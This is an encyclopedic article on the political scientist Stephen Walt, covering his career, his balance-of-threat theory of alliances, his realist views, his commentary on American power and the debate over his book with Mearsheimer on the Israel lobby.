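# Stephen Walt: academic career, books and public views

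## Education, academic posts and the realist tradition

Stephen M. Walt (born 1955) is an American political scientist and the Robert and Renée Belfer Professor of International Affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's graduate school of public policy. He belongs to the realist school, which explains world politics mainly by power and states' search for security. Scholars of international relations read him above all for *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), which argued that states form alliances against threats, not power alone. A wider public knows him from *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), a disputed book he wrote with John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago. He is also known for criticizing American foreign policy in *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018) and in a column for the magazine *Foreign Policy*.

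### From Stanford to Chicago

Walt's father was a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos laboratory and read a good deal of military history, and Walt took up both interests. He entered Stanford University intending to become a biochemist but gave up the plan after about a year of chemistry, as he told Jed Macosko in *How effective is American foreign policy?* (2020). He changed to history, found that only international history held his attention, and changed again to international relations. He spent part of his junior year at Stanford's programme in Berlin, where the historian Gordon Craig lectured on the intellectuals of Weimar Germany. Craig argued that they had been irresponsible to turn away from politics and towards art. In Big Think's *Lessons of the Past*, Walt singled out that lecture as the moment he remembered from his undergraduate years.

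He received his BA in 1977 and began graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, that autumn. He had ranked Berkeley last of six graduate schools because he had lived almost all his life in the San Francisco Bay Area and wanted to see somewhere else, but visits to the other campuses changed his mind. He received his MA in 1978 and left California in 1980 before finishing his doctorate. According to *Walt, Stephen M. 1955-*, a biographical entry on Encyclopedia.com, he worked in 1980–81 at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation in Virginia, and then held a research fellowship at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs until 1984. He wrote his dissertation at Harvard, and Berkeley awarded him the PhD in 1983.

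Walt credits timing for much of what came next. Few political science graduate students wanted to study war during the Vietnam War, so a decade later he had few junior security scholars ahead of him. Then relations with the Soviet Union worsened under Ronald Reagan, and universities wanted people who understood arms control. Even so, he got only two interviews and one offer, from Princeton. Princeton hired three international relations specialists that year, and Walt told Macosko he was 95 per cent sure he had been the third choice.

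He stayed at Princeton for five years, with a spell at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, in 1986–87. In that time he turned the dissertation into *The Origins of Alliances*, which won the Edgar S. Furniss National Security Book Award for 1988. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Chicago then offered him tenure. He chose Chicago, where Mearsheimer became his colleague, and taught there from 1989 to 1999. He became a full professor in 1995 and published his second book, *Revolution and War*, in 1996. From that year he was also Master of the Social Science Collegiate Division and Deputy Dean of Social Sciences.

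### The Kennedy School

Walt moved to Harvard and took the Belfer chair in 1999. He became academic dean of the Kennedy School later, though some biographical summaries conflate the two appointments. The Harvard Gazette's *Stephen Walt is named academic dean at KSG* (2002) announced the appointment in January, when the school's dean was Joseph Nye, also a prominent scholar of international relations. Walt succeeded the legal scholar Frederick Schauer that summer and held the post, which oversees the faculty, research, and degree and executive teaching, until 2006.

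Walt is also the long-standing faculty chair of the International Security Program at the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. The centre edits *International Security*, a leading quarterly in the field, and lists Walt as co-chair of the journal's editorial board. He also co-edits Cornell Studies in Security Affairs, a book series from the press that published his first two books. He sat on the board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from 1992 to 2001, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a fellow in May 2005.

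Walt also received the 2015 Distinguished Senior Scholar award of the International Studies Association, the main professional body in the field. The Weatherhead Center's *ISA 2015 Distinguished Senior Scholar Award* (2014), a Harvard notice, congratulated him on it on 9 October 2014. Biographies therefore differ on the year, with the Belfer Center giving 2014, when the news came out, and the Fletcher Security Review's *The Past Present and Future of Realism* (2024), a long interview with Walt, giving 2015. Kenneth Waltz, Walt's teacher at Berkeley, received the association's award for security studies in 2010, according to the Saltzman Institute, a research institute at Columbia University.

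Walt has never worked in government, though he has been a consultant for the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Center for Naval Analyses and the National Defense University. He told Macosko that he would have liked a government post, but that his views on foreign policy, including those on the Israel lobby, had ruled it out. The outside organization closest to his opinions is the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank that argues for American military restraint. He sits on its board, according to his Harvard Kennedy School faculty page, *Stephen Walt*.

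Walt still holds the Belfer chair, according to the most recent dated source, the author's note to his *Foreign Policy* column of 17 August 2026, *The Top 10 Ways Trump Has Made America Weaker*.

### What he learned from Kenneth Waltz

Waltz (1924–2013) taught at Berkeley from 1971 and published *Theory of International Politics* in 1979, while Walt was a graduate student there. The book recast an older tradition. Walt told the Fletcher Security Review that writers such as G. Lowes Dickinson, before the First World War, and Nicholas Spykman, in the 1930s, were already thinking as realists. E. H. Carr then made the realist case against the hope that law and disarmament would keep the peace after 1918. Walt argued that this hope failed partly because several major powers wanted to overturn the post-war settlement, and partly because agreements such as the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which claimed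 to outlaw war, could not restrain them. After 1945, Hans Morgenthau and George Kennan made realism central to American debate.

Morgenthau and other classical realists traced the struggle for power largely to human nature. Waltz looked for its cause in the situation states face, which he called anarchy. Here the word means that no authority above states can protect them from one another, and it does not imply chaos. A citizen can call the police when attacked or go to court with a grievance, but an invaded state can only ask for help that nobody is obliged to give.

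With no protector to rely on, each state must provide for its own security and stay prepared for force, since any other state may use it. How much a state has to fear, and what it can do about it, depends on its strength relative to the others. The distribution of power therefore matters more in Waltz's theory than the character of governments, and states with very different beliefs and constitutions end up behaving in similar ways. When one state grows too strong, the others tend to arm or join forces against it, which realists call balancing. This theory, which derives the behaviour of states from anarchy and the distribution of power, is called structural realism, or neorealism.

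Waltz meant his theory to explain recurring patterns, such as the similar rivalries between Athens and Sparta and between the United States and the Soviet Union. He did not mean it to predict what a given government would do in a given year, and he said plainly that it was not a theory of foreign policy.

Walt has called the theory brilliant, and he kept its starting point. He was drawn to realism more generally because the same few ideas applied to empires, city-states and nation-states, and because he thought it had a better record than rival theories. Liberal theorists, for instance, expect democracies to behave quite differently from autocracies, but Walt finds only limited evidence that they do. Many liberals would answer that established democracies have very rarely fought one another, which is harder for realists to explain than his remark suggests.

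### Realism as a theory of gravity

Most of Walt's students at the Kennedy School are heading for practical work. Explaining what realism can offer them, he told the Fletcher Security Review that it is like the theory of gravity. Gravity does not stop anyone from designing an aeroplane that flies, but a designer who ignores it will build planes that never get off the ground or crash a lot. Realism similarly describes the conditions in which policymakers have to operate, but does not determine their goals.

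Climate change shows what this means in practice. Realists accept that states cooperate every day, on trade or air traffic control, and that they build institutions to make cooperation easier. But governments may disagree about how serious warming is, and even if they agree on that, they may disagree about the remedy or who should pay for it. There is no world government to impose an answer or punish a state that breaks its word. Walt concludes that a solution will be very hard to reach even when the reasons for one are compelling, but he does not say it is impossible.

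He also draws general advice for leaders from the theory. They should watch relative power but also consider the interests of other states, because a state that ignores those interests provokes opposition and ends up worse off. They should expect military force to fail at some tasks, and they should hesitate to conclude that a rival is wicked, because states with very different values do much the same things to make themselves secure.

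An object always falls, but a state can ignore realist advice for years, and a very strong state can do so for longest. Walt accepts this. The Saltzman Institute's summary of his Waltz Lecture at Columbia, *Third Annual Kenneth N. Waltz Lecture in International Relations*, contrasted prudent states, which avoid squandering their power, with extremely powerful ones, which often become over-committed. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, given while he was writing *The Hell of Good Intentions*, he described realism as a baseline for how states *should* respond to anarchy. Real leaders misjudge their position, lack information or serve themselves. Asked whether realism or his own theory could incorporate greed and folly, he said he did not see how, though he now gives both more weight than he did as a graduate student.

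That answer is candid, but if prudent conduct confirms the theory and reckless conduct counts as a mistake, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Walt deals with this problem by treating realism as a starting point and bringing in domestic politics or another theory when a case calls for it. He wants undergraduates to learn several theories for the same reason.

Realists disagree about basic things. Walt thinks a world with several great powers is less stable than one with one or two, while Morgenthau thought several was better because it left more room to adjust. Waltz and Robert Jervis believed that nuclear weapons would greatly reduce rivalry between the states that had them, because attacking a nuclear power would be suicidal. Mearsheimer and Keir Lieber reply that the competition shifted to the search for a first-strike advantage. Walt says he is torn. He finds the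 argument for deterrence very powerful, but he notices that the nuclear powers do not act as if they believed it.

### Defensive and offensive realism

Realists disagree about how much power a state needs to be safe, and this is the disagreement that matters most for placing Walt. Defensive realists hold that states usually gain security by restraint, because a bid for dominance frightens others into combining against it. Reading notes from MIT Seminar XXI, a course for national-security officials, name Walt as an example of this branch and summarize its view that states seek security rather than maximum power. Offensive realists, of whom Mearsheimer is the best known, also start from anarchy but conclude that states gain security by seeking dominance, because a state that controls its own region has no dangerous neighbours left. In their view, a state that has a chance of gaining such control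 should try.

Walt makes a historical case against trying to dominate a region in International Security's *The Realist Debate over How to Respond to China* (2025), a podcast on his article *Hedging on Hegemony* (2025). France tried to dominate Europe under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon. Germany tried twice in the twentieth century, and Japan tried in Asia in the 1930s. All of them failed, most of them disastrously. Napoleonic France lost a million soldiers and had its old monarchy restored, and Germany was divided for four decades. Walt argues that they failed because each attempt provoked a coalition much stronger than the state that made it, and because modern nationalism made conquered peoples hard to control.

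The one success is the United States in the Western Hemisphere, and Walt explains why others could not easily repeat it. The European powers were far away and busy with each other. The country grew slowly, over a century or more. Native American peoples resisted, but disease had weakened them and their many separate communities found it hard to act together. After 1812 the United States fought no other great power during its rise, and its diplomats worked to persuade Europe that the new republic did not intend to overturn the whole order of states.

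The argument is strong as advice, since five ruinous failures are a good reason not to make a sixth attempt, but it is weaker as a description of how great powers behave. An offensive realist can point out that France, Germany and Japan did all try, which is roughly what one would expect from the theory, and that the one state to succeed became the most secure great power in the world. The number of cases is also small. In the 2025 article, Walt judged that a Chinese bid for hegemony in Asia would probably fail, but in May 2026 he wrote in *Foreign Policy*, under the title *Chinese Hegemony Might Be Happening*, that the old reasons for doubt no longer held as well as they had.

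In 2024 Walt placed himself "more in the defensive realist camp", but in *In Conversation With...Stephen M. Walt* (2019) he had said that the term did not completely capture his outlook. He also did not consider himself a strict structural realist like Waltz or Mearsheimer, because he gives more weight than they do to geography, military doctrine and what states believe about each other's intentions. His emphasis on these factors goes back to his dissertation and to a pattern of Cold War alliances that Waltz's theory did not seem to fit.

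## Why states form alliances and how they respond to American power

### The Cold War puzzle

After 1945, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan all sided with the United States, even though it had the world's largest economy and stayed ahead of the Soviet Union on most measures of strength throughout the Cold War. Most Soviet allies were weak states in Eastern Europe and the developing world. According to Oliver Stuenkel's *Book review* (2013), the American alliance system contained three times as many people as the Soviet one. These alignments contradict the idea that states combine against the strongest power, which implies that most states should have combined against the United States.

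This was the puzzle behind Walt's dissertation. He told the Fletcher Security Review that it took him a long time to reach his answer, which was that power is only one part of what makes another state dangerous. He set out this balance-of-threat theory in a 1985 article and in *The Origins of Alliances* two years later.

A state that faces a serious external threat can balance, by joining others against the source of the danger, or bandwagon, by siding with it. Walt argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that balancing is usually safer, because a state that joins the dominant power has to trust in "its continued benevolence", while weaker allies cannot easily dominate their partners. A new member also has more influence on the weaker side, which needs its help more.

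Walt judged how threatening a state is by its total power, its proximity, its offensive capability and its perceived intentions. Total power includes resources such as population and industry, while offensive capability is the narrower ability to seize territory. During the Cold War, the United States was more threatening than the Soviet Union only in total power.

The Soviet Union was more alarming than the United States to the medium powers of Europe and Asia because it lay next to them, while the United States lay across an ocean. The Soviet army was also large and designed for conquest. Branislav Slantchev (2001), in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*, summarizes Walt's account of how geography added to the problem: the Soviet Union might have had to fight on several fronts, so it adopted an offensive doctrine and bought weapons to match, which frightened its neighbours further. Soviet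 leaders also openly promised to spread communism, while Washington had no territorial ambitions in Europe or Asia. The same reasoning applies to Cuba, whose revolutionary government had a hostile United States as a close neighbour and looked to Moscow for protection.

Walt did not give the four sources fixed weights. He thought nobody could say in advance which would matter most in a particular case.

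American officials often assumed that states bandwagon. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt cited a 1953 National Security Council paper warning that allies who doubted American resolve would be tempted towards neutrality. Fear of such defections later helped to keep the United States in Vietnam. If states usually balance, these fears were exaggerated, because allies who felt threatened by Moscow had their own reasons to resist it and would not switch sides after an American defeat in a distant country.

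### Alliances in the Middle East, 1955–1979

To test the theory, Walt studied the alliances that Middle Eastern states made with each other and with the superpowers between 1955 and 1979. He counted informal security cooperation as well as formal treaties. He found 36 alliances and classified 86 national decisions, because each member had made its own choice to join. Balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. The superpowers chose partners to oppose each other, but the regional states cared little about the global balance and reacted mainly to their neighbours.

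Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser is the clearest example. In 1955 Iraq sought regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance, and Syria, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Jordan sided with Egypt. Nasser's success then made Egypt look more dangerous than Iraq, and by 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan had broken with Egypt and moved towards Iraq. Arab governments formed an effective coalition against Israel only in 1973, after Nasser had died and Egypt had stopped trying to dominate the Arab world.

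States did occasionally bandwagon. As Slantchev summarizes the findings, they were more likely to do so when they were too weak to help a defensive coalition, when no useful ally was available, or when a war was nearly over and the winner was obvious. They also had to hope that the threatening state would become less aggressive once they gave way.

Walt found only a modest link between ideology and alliance, strongest in the ties between the superpowers and their regional partners. Some shared beliefs drove states apart. Pan-Arabism called for a single Arab nation, so the governments that professed it had to settle who would lead. Egypt's union with Syria lasted only from 1958 to 1961. Monarchies could cooperate more easily because their shared beliefs did not require any of them to give up its throne.

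Foreign aid did little to create allies where political goals differed. The Soviet Union armed Egypt heavily, and Egypt still moved to the American side in the 1970s. Even generous patrons had limited leverage, since a recipient could turn to the other superpower and usually cared more about the issue at stake than the patron did. Political penetration, meaning attempts to influence another state's politics from within, tended to backfire when it threatened the government in power. Walt thought pro-Israel groups in the United States were more effective because Americans accepted lobbying as legitimate and the groups' aims were limited.

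The study tested the theory much more broadly than a few well-chosen examples could have. However, it covered only one region over a quarter of a century, and all the states there faced serious external threats.

### Bandwagoning for profit

The best-known criticism of Walt's theory is Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), which argued that Walt's definitions "stack the deck" in favour of balancing. Walt defined bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and then looked at threatened states, so his cases reveal little about how states choose allies when they are not under threat.

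States also join the stronger side to gain something. Italy declared war on France in 1940, when Germany had nearly won, because it hoped to gain territory. Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 mainly for what he could gain, not because he feared Japan or the United States. Walt had himself cited both cases as bandwagoning for spoils, but his test did not account for states that felt safe and saw an opportunity. Schweller concluded that Walt had a theory of how states respond to threats, not a general theory of alliances.

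Schweller's objection seems right. His examples are compatible with Walt's finding that threatened states usually balance. But the Middle Eastern evidence cannot support Walt's broader claim that balancing predominates in international politics, because ambitious and unthreatened states may behave differently.

Schweller sided with Walt on other points. Robert Kaufman had argued that the democracies of the 1930s balanced far too slowly against Hitler, in what should have been an easy case for the theory. Schweller accepted Walt's reply that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. In Steven David's idea of "omnibalancing", the leader of a fragile state appeases one foreign adversary to deal with a more dangerous enemy, often at home. Schweller thought the theory could accommodate this too, because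 the leader is still resisting the greatest threat.

But a threat to a ruler is not always a threat to the country, and a theory that treats them alike differs somewhat from Walt's original. In a study of Iran under the Pahlavi shahs, Kerem Türk (2025) found that perceptions of threat were the main influence on foreign policy, but that Walt's theory explained much more when combined with omnibalancing and with hedging, the practice of keeping options open.

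### Measuring a threat before the alliance

Walt's reply to Kaufman also shows a problem with the word "threat". Intentions are harder to establish than distance or tank numbers, so a historian may be tempted to infer them from the alliance they are supposed to explain, assuming that states felt threatened if they formed one and safe if they did not. Kaufman thought Hitler had given ample warning before Munich. Someone who disagrees needs evidence other than Britain and France's slowness to act.

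The theory is more convincing when the evidence of intentions is public and comes before the alliance. Walt's favourite later example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had already invaded Kuwait when some thirty countries joined forces against it, and he told the Fletcher Security Review that their combined GDP was about a hundred times Iraq's. A coalition meant only to match Iraqi power could have been much smaller.

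Walt makes a similar argument about Finland and Sweden, which applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and no closer, but both countries now thought it more willing to take risks. The order of events supports Walt, but neither country applied after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Balance-of-threat theory has no weights for the different sources of threat and no threshold at which states seek allies, so it can explain why the two countries moved toward NATO but not why they took eight more years to apply. Walt says the theory is holding up reasonably well, but adds that he is probably not its most objective judge.

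### Vasquez's charge and Walt's reply

John Vasquez, a political scientist then at Vanderbilt University, made a broader attack in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997). He used a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists may revise a theory to fit awkward evidence, but that a good revision also predicts something new. A research programme degenerates when each revision only explains away the latest failure.

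Vasquez thought realist work on balancing had followed this pattern. Waltz predicted that states would balance against power. Walt found that they often did not. Vasquez thought this clearly falsified Waltz, but Walt presented his own theory as a refinement. Schweller then argued that bandwagoning was common and called that finding realist too. In the longer version of his argument in *The Power of Power Politics*, Vasquez complained that realists could now count balancing against power, balancing against threats and bandwagoning as support for realism. He added that nobody needs realism to know that states oppose threats to themselves when they can.

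In his reply, *The Progressive Power of Realism* (1997), Walt first questioned the test Vasquez had used. He said that historians and philosophers of science had largely abandoned Lakatos's model and, in a passage quoted in 2008 notes on the article, that Vasquez's version of it would condemn most if not all social science. He also thought that Vasquez had mistaken healthy disagreement among realists for decay and had overlooked relevant work. In Walt's view, balance-of-threat theory had led to the discovery of new facts, such as the failure of East European states to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez answered that these were simply more cases of states failing to balance against power, and that the theory would have to explain something else to make progress.

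Vasquez makes the stronger argument about realism as a whole. If Waltz, Walt and Schweller can each be wrong without damaging realism, then evidence that one of them is right does little to support it. His case against Walt's theory is weaker, because he accepts that evidence could refute any single version of realism. Balance-of-threat theory would be hard to defend if strong states with available allies regularly sided with an aggressive neighbour.

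In *Revolution and War* (1996), Walt used his balance-of-threat theory to explain why revolutions so often lead to wars between states, comparing cases including the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. A revolution suddenly changes the balance of threat. The new regime fears that foreign powers will try to overthrow it, foreign governments fear that the revolution will spread, and each side tends to think the other would be easy to defeat. Walt found both fears exaggerated, since revolutions rarely spread and are hard to reverse from outside.

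### Living with American primacy

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 tested Walt's ideas about alliances in a way he could not have had in mind when he wrote his dissertation. The United States now had no equal, and Kenneth Waltz still expected other states, most likely China and Japan, to balance against it. But no great powers formed a military coalition against the United States, and its Cold War allies stayed in their alliances even though the Soviet Union was gone.

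Walt took up the question in a chapter for *America Unrivaled* (2002), edited by G. John Ikenberry, and then in *Taming American Power* (2005). His explanation starts from the same sources of threat. America's relative power had grown, but the country was still an ocean away from the other major powers and had no designs on their territory. In his later column *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he added more mundane reasons. Existing institutions had inertia, American protection was a good deal for allies, and they wanted insurance against an uncertain future. Washington also directed its worst impulses at states that were not its allies. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had more cause to worry and did more to resist.

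Jack Levy and William Thompson argued in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) that the lack of a coalition against the United States was consistent with balance-of-power theory, because the theory was never meant to apply everywhere. European states had often combined against a land power that might conquer the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power, which was more interested in trade than in taking its rivals' territory. This is close to Walt's view of geography and offensive capability, but Levy and Thompson did not think the older theory needed his correction.

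Weaker states still had to deal with American primacy, and most of *Taming American Power* is about how they did so. Walt distinguished strategies of opposition from strategies of accommodation, in which a state tries to use American power to its own advantage. The examples in the table are from the period he was writing about.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposition** | | |
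| Soft balancing | States coordinate their diplomacy to frustrate American policy | France, Germany and Russia jointly opposed a UN resolution authorizing war in Iraq in 2003 |
| Internal balancing | A state builds up its own means of resistance | China acquired missiles that could threaten American forces near Taiwan |
| Balking | A state refuses a request or drags its feet | Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil |
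| Binding | States use common rules to limit American choices | A World Trade Organization ruling helped to end American steel tariffs in 2003 |
| Blackmail | A state demands concessions in return for not causing trouble | North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994 in exchange for fuel oil and promised reactors |
| Delegitimation | Opponents attack America's moral right to lead | Critics abroad used the Abu Ghraib prison photographs to discredit the occupation of Iraq |
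| **Accommodation** | | |
| Bandwagoning | A state gives way to American pressure | Libya abandoned its programmes for weapons of mass destruction in 2003 |
| Regional balancing | A state uses American protection against a neighbour | Kuwait hosted American forces as a defence against Iraq |
| Bonding | A leader seeks influence through close personal and political ties | Tony Blair supported the Iraq war and hoped to shape American policy |
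| Penetration | A state or its supporters work through American domestic politics | Armenian-American groups helped to secure limits on aid to Azerbaijan in 1992 |

In the book, Walt concluded that the United States should use its power with restraint to make it less alarming, and he recommended offshore balancing as the way to do so.

Soft balancing became the most disputed item on the list. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth objected that its advocates had given a new name to ordinary bargaining. They argued that governments oppose American policies for many reasons unrelated to fear of American power, including commercial interests, regional security, domestic elections and disagreement with the policy itself. Gerhard Schröder, for example, had campaigned against an Iraq war in a close German election in 2002. Russia, whose nuclear industry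 badly needed customers, helped Iran build a nuclear reactor.

Walt had defined soft balancing as states coordinating to get results that Washington opposes and that none of them could get alone. French, German and Russian diplomacy in 2003 fits that definition whatever Schröder's motives were. But balance-of-threat theory is about motives, so the episode supports it only if concern about American power was an important reason for their opposition to the war. Brooks and Wohlforth showed how hard that is to establish. The three governments also failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq, and France and Germany remained American allies afterwards.

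### The reaction to Trump

Donald Trump's second term was a sharper test of Walt's balance-of-threat theory, because the threat from America changed much faster than the distribution of power. In a *Foreign Policy* column on 23 January 2026, Walt argued that Trump had done almost everything the theory warns against. Trump had announced territorial ambitions towards Canada, Greenland and Panama, used tariffs to coerce friendly governments and threatened force against Denmark, a NATO ally. Allies' view of American intentions had changed, even though America had not moved any closer to them or suddenly become much stronger.

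At first most allies did not resist Trump. Keir Starmer in Britain, Lee Jae-myung in South Korea and Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, tried flattery and small concessions, which looks more like accommodation than balancing. Walt explained that breaking with the United States is damaging and that organizing a counterweight is difficult, since each state would prefer the others to bear the burden. He thought flattery and concessions had failed because Trump took every concession as a reason to ask for more.

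Walt saw Canada as an example of the change he expected. Prime Minister Mark Carney had gone to Beijing that month to outline a new strategic partnership, and then told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries caught between the great powers could compete for favour or combine. European leaders were also becoming firmer. Walt took these responses as evidence for his theory, though he thought Washington could still reverse the trend if it changed course. The responses he described were diplomatic and economic, and none amounted to a military alliance against the United States.

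## The argument over the Israel lobby

*Taming American Power* devoted about fifteen pages to pro-Israel groups in the United States. Walt called them an important influence on Middle East policy but not the only one. A year later, he and John Mearsheimer argued that these groups had far more influence than he had described in the book.

The *Atlantic* had commissioned an article from Walt and John Mearsheimer in autumn 2002. According to their reply to critics, *Setting the Record Straight* (2006), they worked with its editors until January 2005, when the magazine rejected the piece. They had given up on finding an American outlet when a professor who had seen the manuscript suggested the *London Review of Books*. It published *The Israel Lobby* on 23 March 2006, and the Kennedy School, where Walt was still academic dean, posted an 81-page version with full notes as a working paper. Harvard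 removed its logo from the paper within days, and the school later posted a 15,000-word response by the law professor Alan Dershowitz. Walt and Mearsheimer published a book, *The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy*, in 2007.

### Who belongs to the lobby

Mearsheimer and Walt use "the lobby" for a loose coalition of individuals and organizations that work to move American foreign policy in a pro-Israel direction. In the book's introduction, excerpted on the website Truthdig, they write that it has no central leadership and is not a cabal or conspiracy. Its best-known member is the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which lobbies Congress. The coalition, as they describe it, also includes donors, think tanks, Christian Zionists and many neoconservatives, who wanted to use American power to transform the Middle East. They do not treat American Jews in general as members, since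 many have little attachment to Israel or oppose the lobby's positions.

Members of the lobby are committed to what Walt and Mearsheimer call the special relationship, which means generous American support even when Israel does things that Washington opposes. In *Is It Love or the Lobby?* (2009), a reply to the political scientist Jerome Slater, they include Americans for Peace Now in the lobby because it opposes any cut in aid, but exclude Jewish Voice for Peace because it would make aid conditional on an end to the occupation of the West Bank.

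Slater wanted to count only groups that lobby officials directly. Walt and Mearsheimer answered that the environmental movement is also larger than Greenpeace, and that his definition would leave out donors, think tanks and groups that monitor the media. Their definition describes a political movement well enough, but the more kinds of people the lobby includes, the easier it is to find a member close to any decision.

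### How exceptional American support is

The working paper *The Israel Lobby and US Foreign Policy* (2006) put direct American aid to Israel since the Second World War at well over $140 billion in 2003 dollars. Israel received about $3 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the foreign aid budget and about $500 for each Israeli, although its income per head was close to that of South Korea or Spain. Israel got the whole sum at the start of the year, so it could earn interest on the money, and it could spend about a quarter of its military aid on its own arms industry. Since 1982 the United States had vetoed 32 Security Council resolutions critical of Israel, more than the vetoes cast by all the other members combined.

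These totals are less open to dispute than the claim that the support is unconditional. Daniel Levy, a former Israeli negotiator, thought Mearsheimer and Walt had a potent case but had neglected occasions when presidents confronted Israel, such as the first President Bush's dispute over loan guarantees and Bill Clinton's clash with Benjamin Netanyahu over the Wye River agreement. The Institute for Palestine Studies reprinted his article with other responses in *The Israeli Lobby* (2006). Mearsheimer and Walt reply that they never said the lobby won every dispute, and their book describes American aid as "largely" unconditional, which is easier to defend.

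### Strategic interest

Mearsheimer and Walt next argue that strategy cannot explain American support for Israel. They accept that Israel was useful during the Cold War, when it defeated Soviet clients and supplied intelligence, but they say that supporting it also harmed American interests. Emergency military aid to Israel in the 1973 war, for example, set off an Arab oil embargo. In 1991 the United States could not use Israeli bases against Iraq without breaking up its coalition, and it had to divert Patriot missile batteries to keep Israel out of the fighting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Israel's supporters said that the two countries faced a common terrorist threat. Mearsheimer and Walt argue that the United States was a target partly because it supported Israel.

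AIPAC maintains that the partnership helps both countries meet growing threats in the region. A more difficult objection for Walt and Mearsheimer is that the alliance may have harmed the United States less than they suppose. Ben Fishman argued in *The 'Israel Lobby'* (2008) that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Jordan were willing to help against al-Qaeda regardless of what was happening between Israelis and Palestinians. Fishman worked at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, which Walt and Mearsheimer count as part of the lobby. But Joseph Massad of Columbia University, a severe critic of Israel, similarly argued that the United States had backed Israel for decades while keeping its alliances with most Arab governments.

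Walt and Mearsheimer answer that support for Israel angers the Arab public, which makes leaders reluctant to help openly and makes it easier for extremists to recruit. Fishman's own evidence partly supports this. In the summer of 2001, Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia refused to meet President Bush because of American policy towards the Palestinians. The alliance clearly had drawbacks, but whether they outweighed the benefits is a matter of judgement. Much of the book's argument depends on that judgement, because if the policy serves American interests, those interests are enough to explain it without a lobby.

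Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, praised Walt and Mearsheimer's courage but found their thesis unconvincing. He asked for whom American policy in the Middle East had failed, since energy companies had made enormous profits and the United States had largely kept control of the region's oil. In his view, the American alliance with Israel became firm when Israel defeated the secular Arab nationalists who threatened those interests, and the lobby began to grow quickly at the same time. Joseph Massad thought that without the lobby the details and intensity of American policy would change, but not its direction.

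Mearsheimer and Walt reply that oil companies and the Saudi royal family have far less influence on American policy than the lobby does. This is a good answer to the claim that oil companies dictate policy, but a weaker one to Chomsky, whose argument was also about the government's own strategy for controlling the region.

### Moral grounds and public opinion

Mearsheimer and Walt say there is a strong moral case for Israel's existence, and that the United States should help it if its survival were in danger. They deny that this justifies unconditional support. Israel was already the strongest military power in the Middle East, and no other democracy received so much help. In their view, Israel's treatment of the Palestinians gave it no moral claim to American favour over them.

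Even if Mearsheimer and Walt are right, their argument shows only that moral reasons do not justify American support for Israel. Americans might still support Israel for reasons that the two men consider poor. Slater, who was even more critical of American policy than they were, attributed the special relationship to religious and cultural affinity and broad public sympathy.

Mearsheimer and Walt responded by citing polls. In a 2005 survey by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, 78 per cent of Americans said that Washington should favour neither Israel nor the Palestinians. In a 2003 poll, more than 60 per cent were willing to withhold aid if Israel resisted American pressure to settle the conflict. These figures suggest that voters would have tolerated a more even-handed policy, but they don't show that voters cared enough to demand one. That fits Mearsheimer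 and Walt's account of interest groups, in which a committed minority often prevails because most people are indifferent.

### Lobbying as the main cause

Mearsheimer and Walt reject the strategic and moral explanations for the special relationship and conclude that the lobby is its main cause. Pro-Israel donors can finance an unfriendly politician's opponent, and AIPAC helps to draft legislation and gather votes. In December 1982, after Israel's invasion of Lebanon, Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, personally lobbied Congress against an extra $250 million in military aid to Israel, but Congress approved it.

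Influence on presidents is harder to observe because officials may drop an idea before anyone objects. Aaron David Miller, a longtime American negotiator in the Middle East, admitted that he and his colleagues too often practiced "preemptive self-censorship" about ideas Israel would dislike.

Robert Lieberman, a scholar of American politics, argued in 2009 that the evidence did not support such a strong causal claim. Most of the authors' detailed cases combined heavy lobbying with a pro-Israel outcome. To find out whether lobbying caused that outcome, they needed to compare these with cases where lobbying was light or where heavy lobbying failed. Lieberman also thought that Congress reflected public sympathy for Israel, and that campaign money mattered less than the authors supposed. Pro-Israel sources gave Clinton's 1996 campaign only $7,000, for instance.

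Mearsheimer and Walt answered in *The Blind Man and the Elephant in the Room* (2009) that they had discussed contrary cases, including the Suez crisis of 1956 and the sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia in 1981. They said they had relied mainly on process-tracing, which means following the steps that led to a decision. They also argued that American support had continued after the Cold War even though Israel's strategic value had fallen, which pointed to the lobby's influence. The $7,000 figure, they said, covered political action committees and left out individual donors, who give far more.

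Mearsheimer and Walt are right about the money. Their argument about the Cold War is weaker, because it assumes the disputed point that Israel had become a strategic burden. Their appeal to self-censorship also makes the theory hard to test, since the absence of a dispute can count as evidence of the lobby's power.

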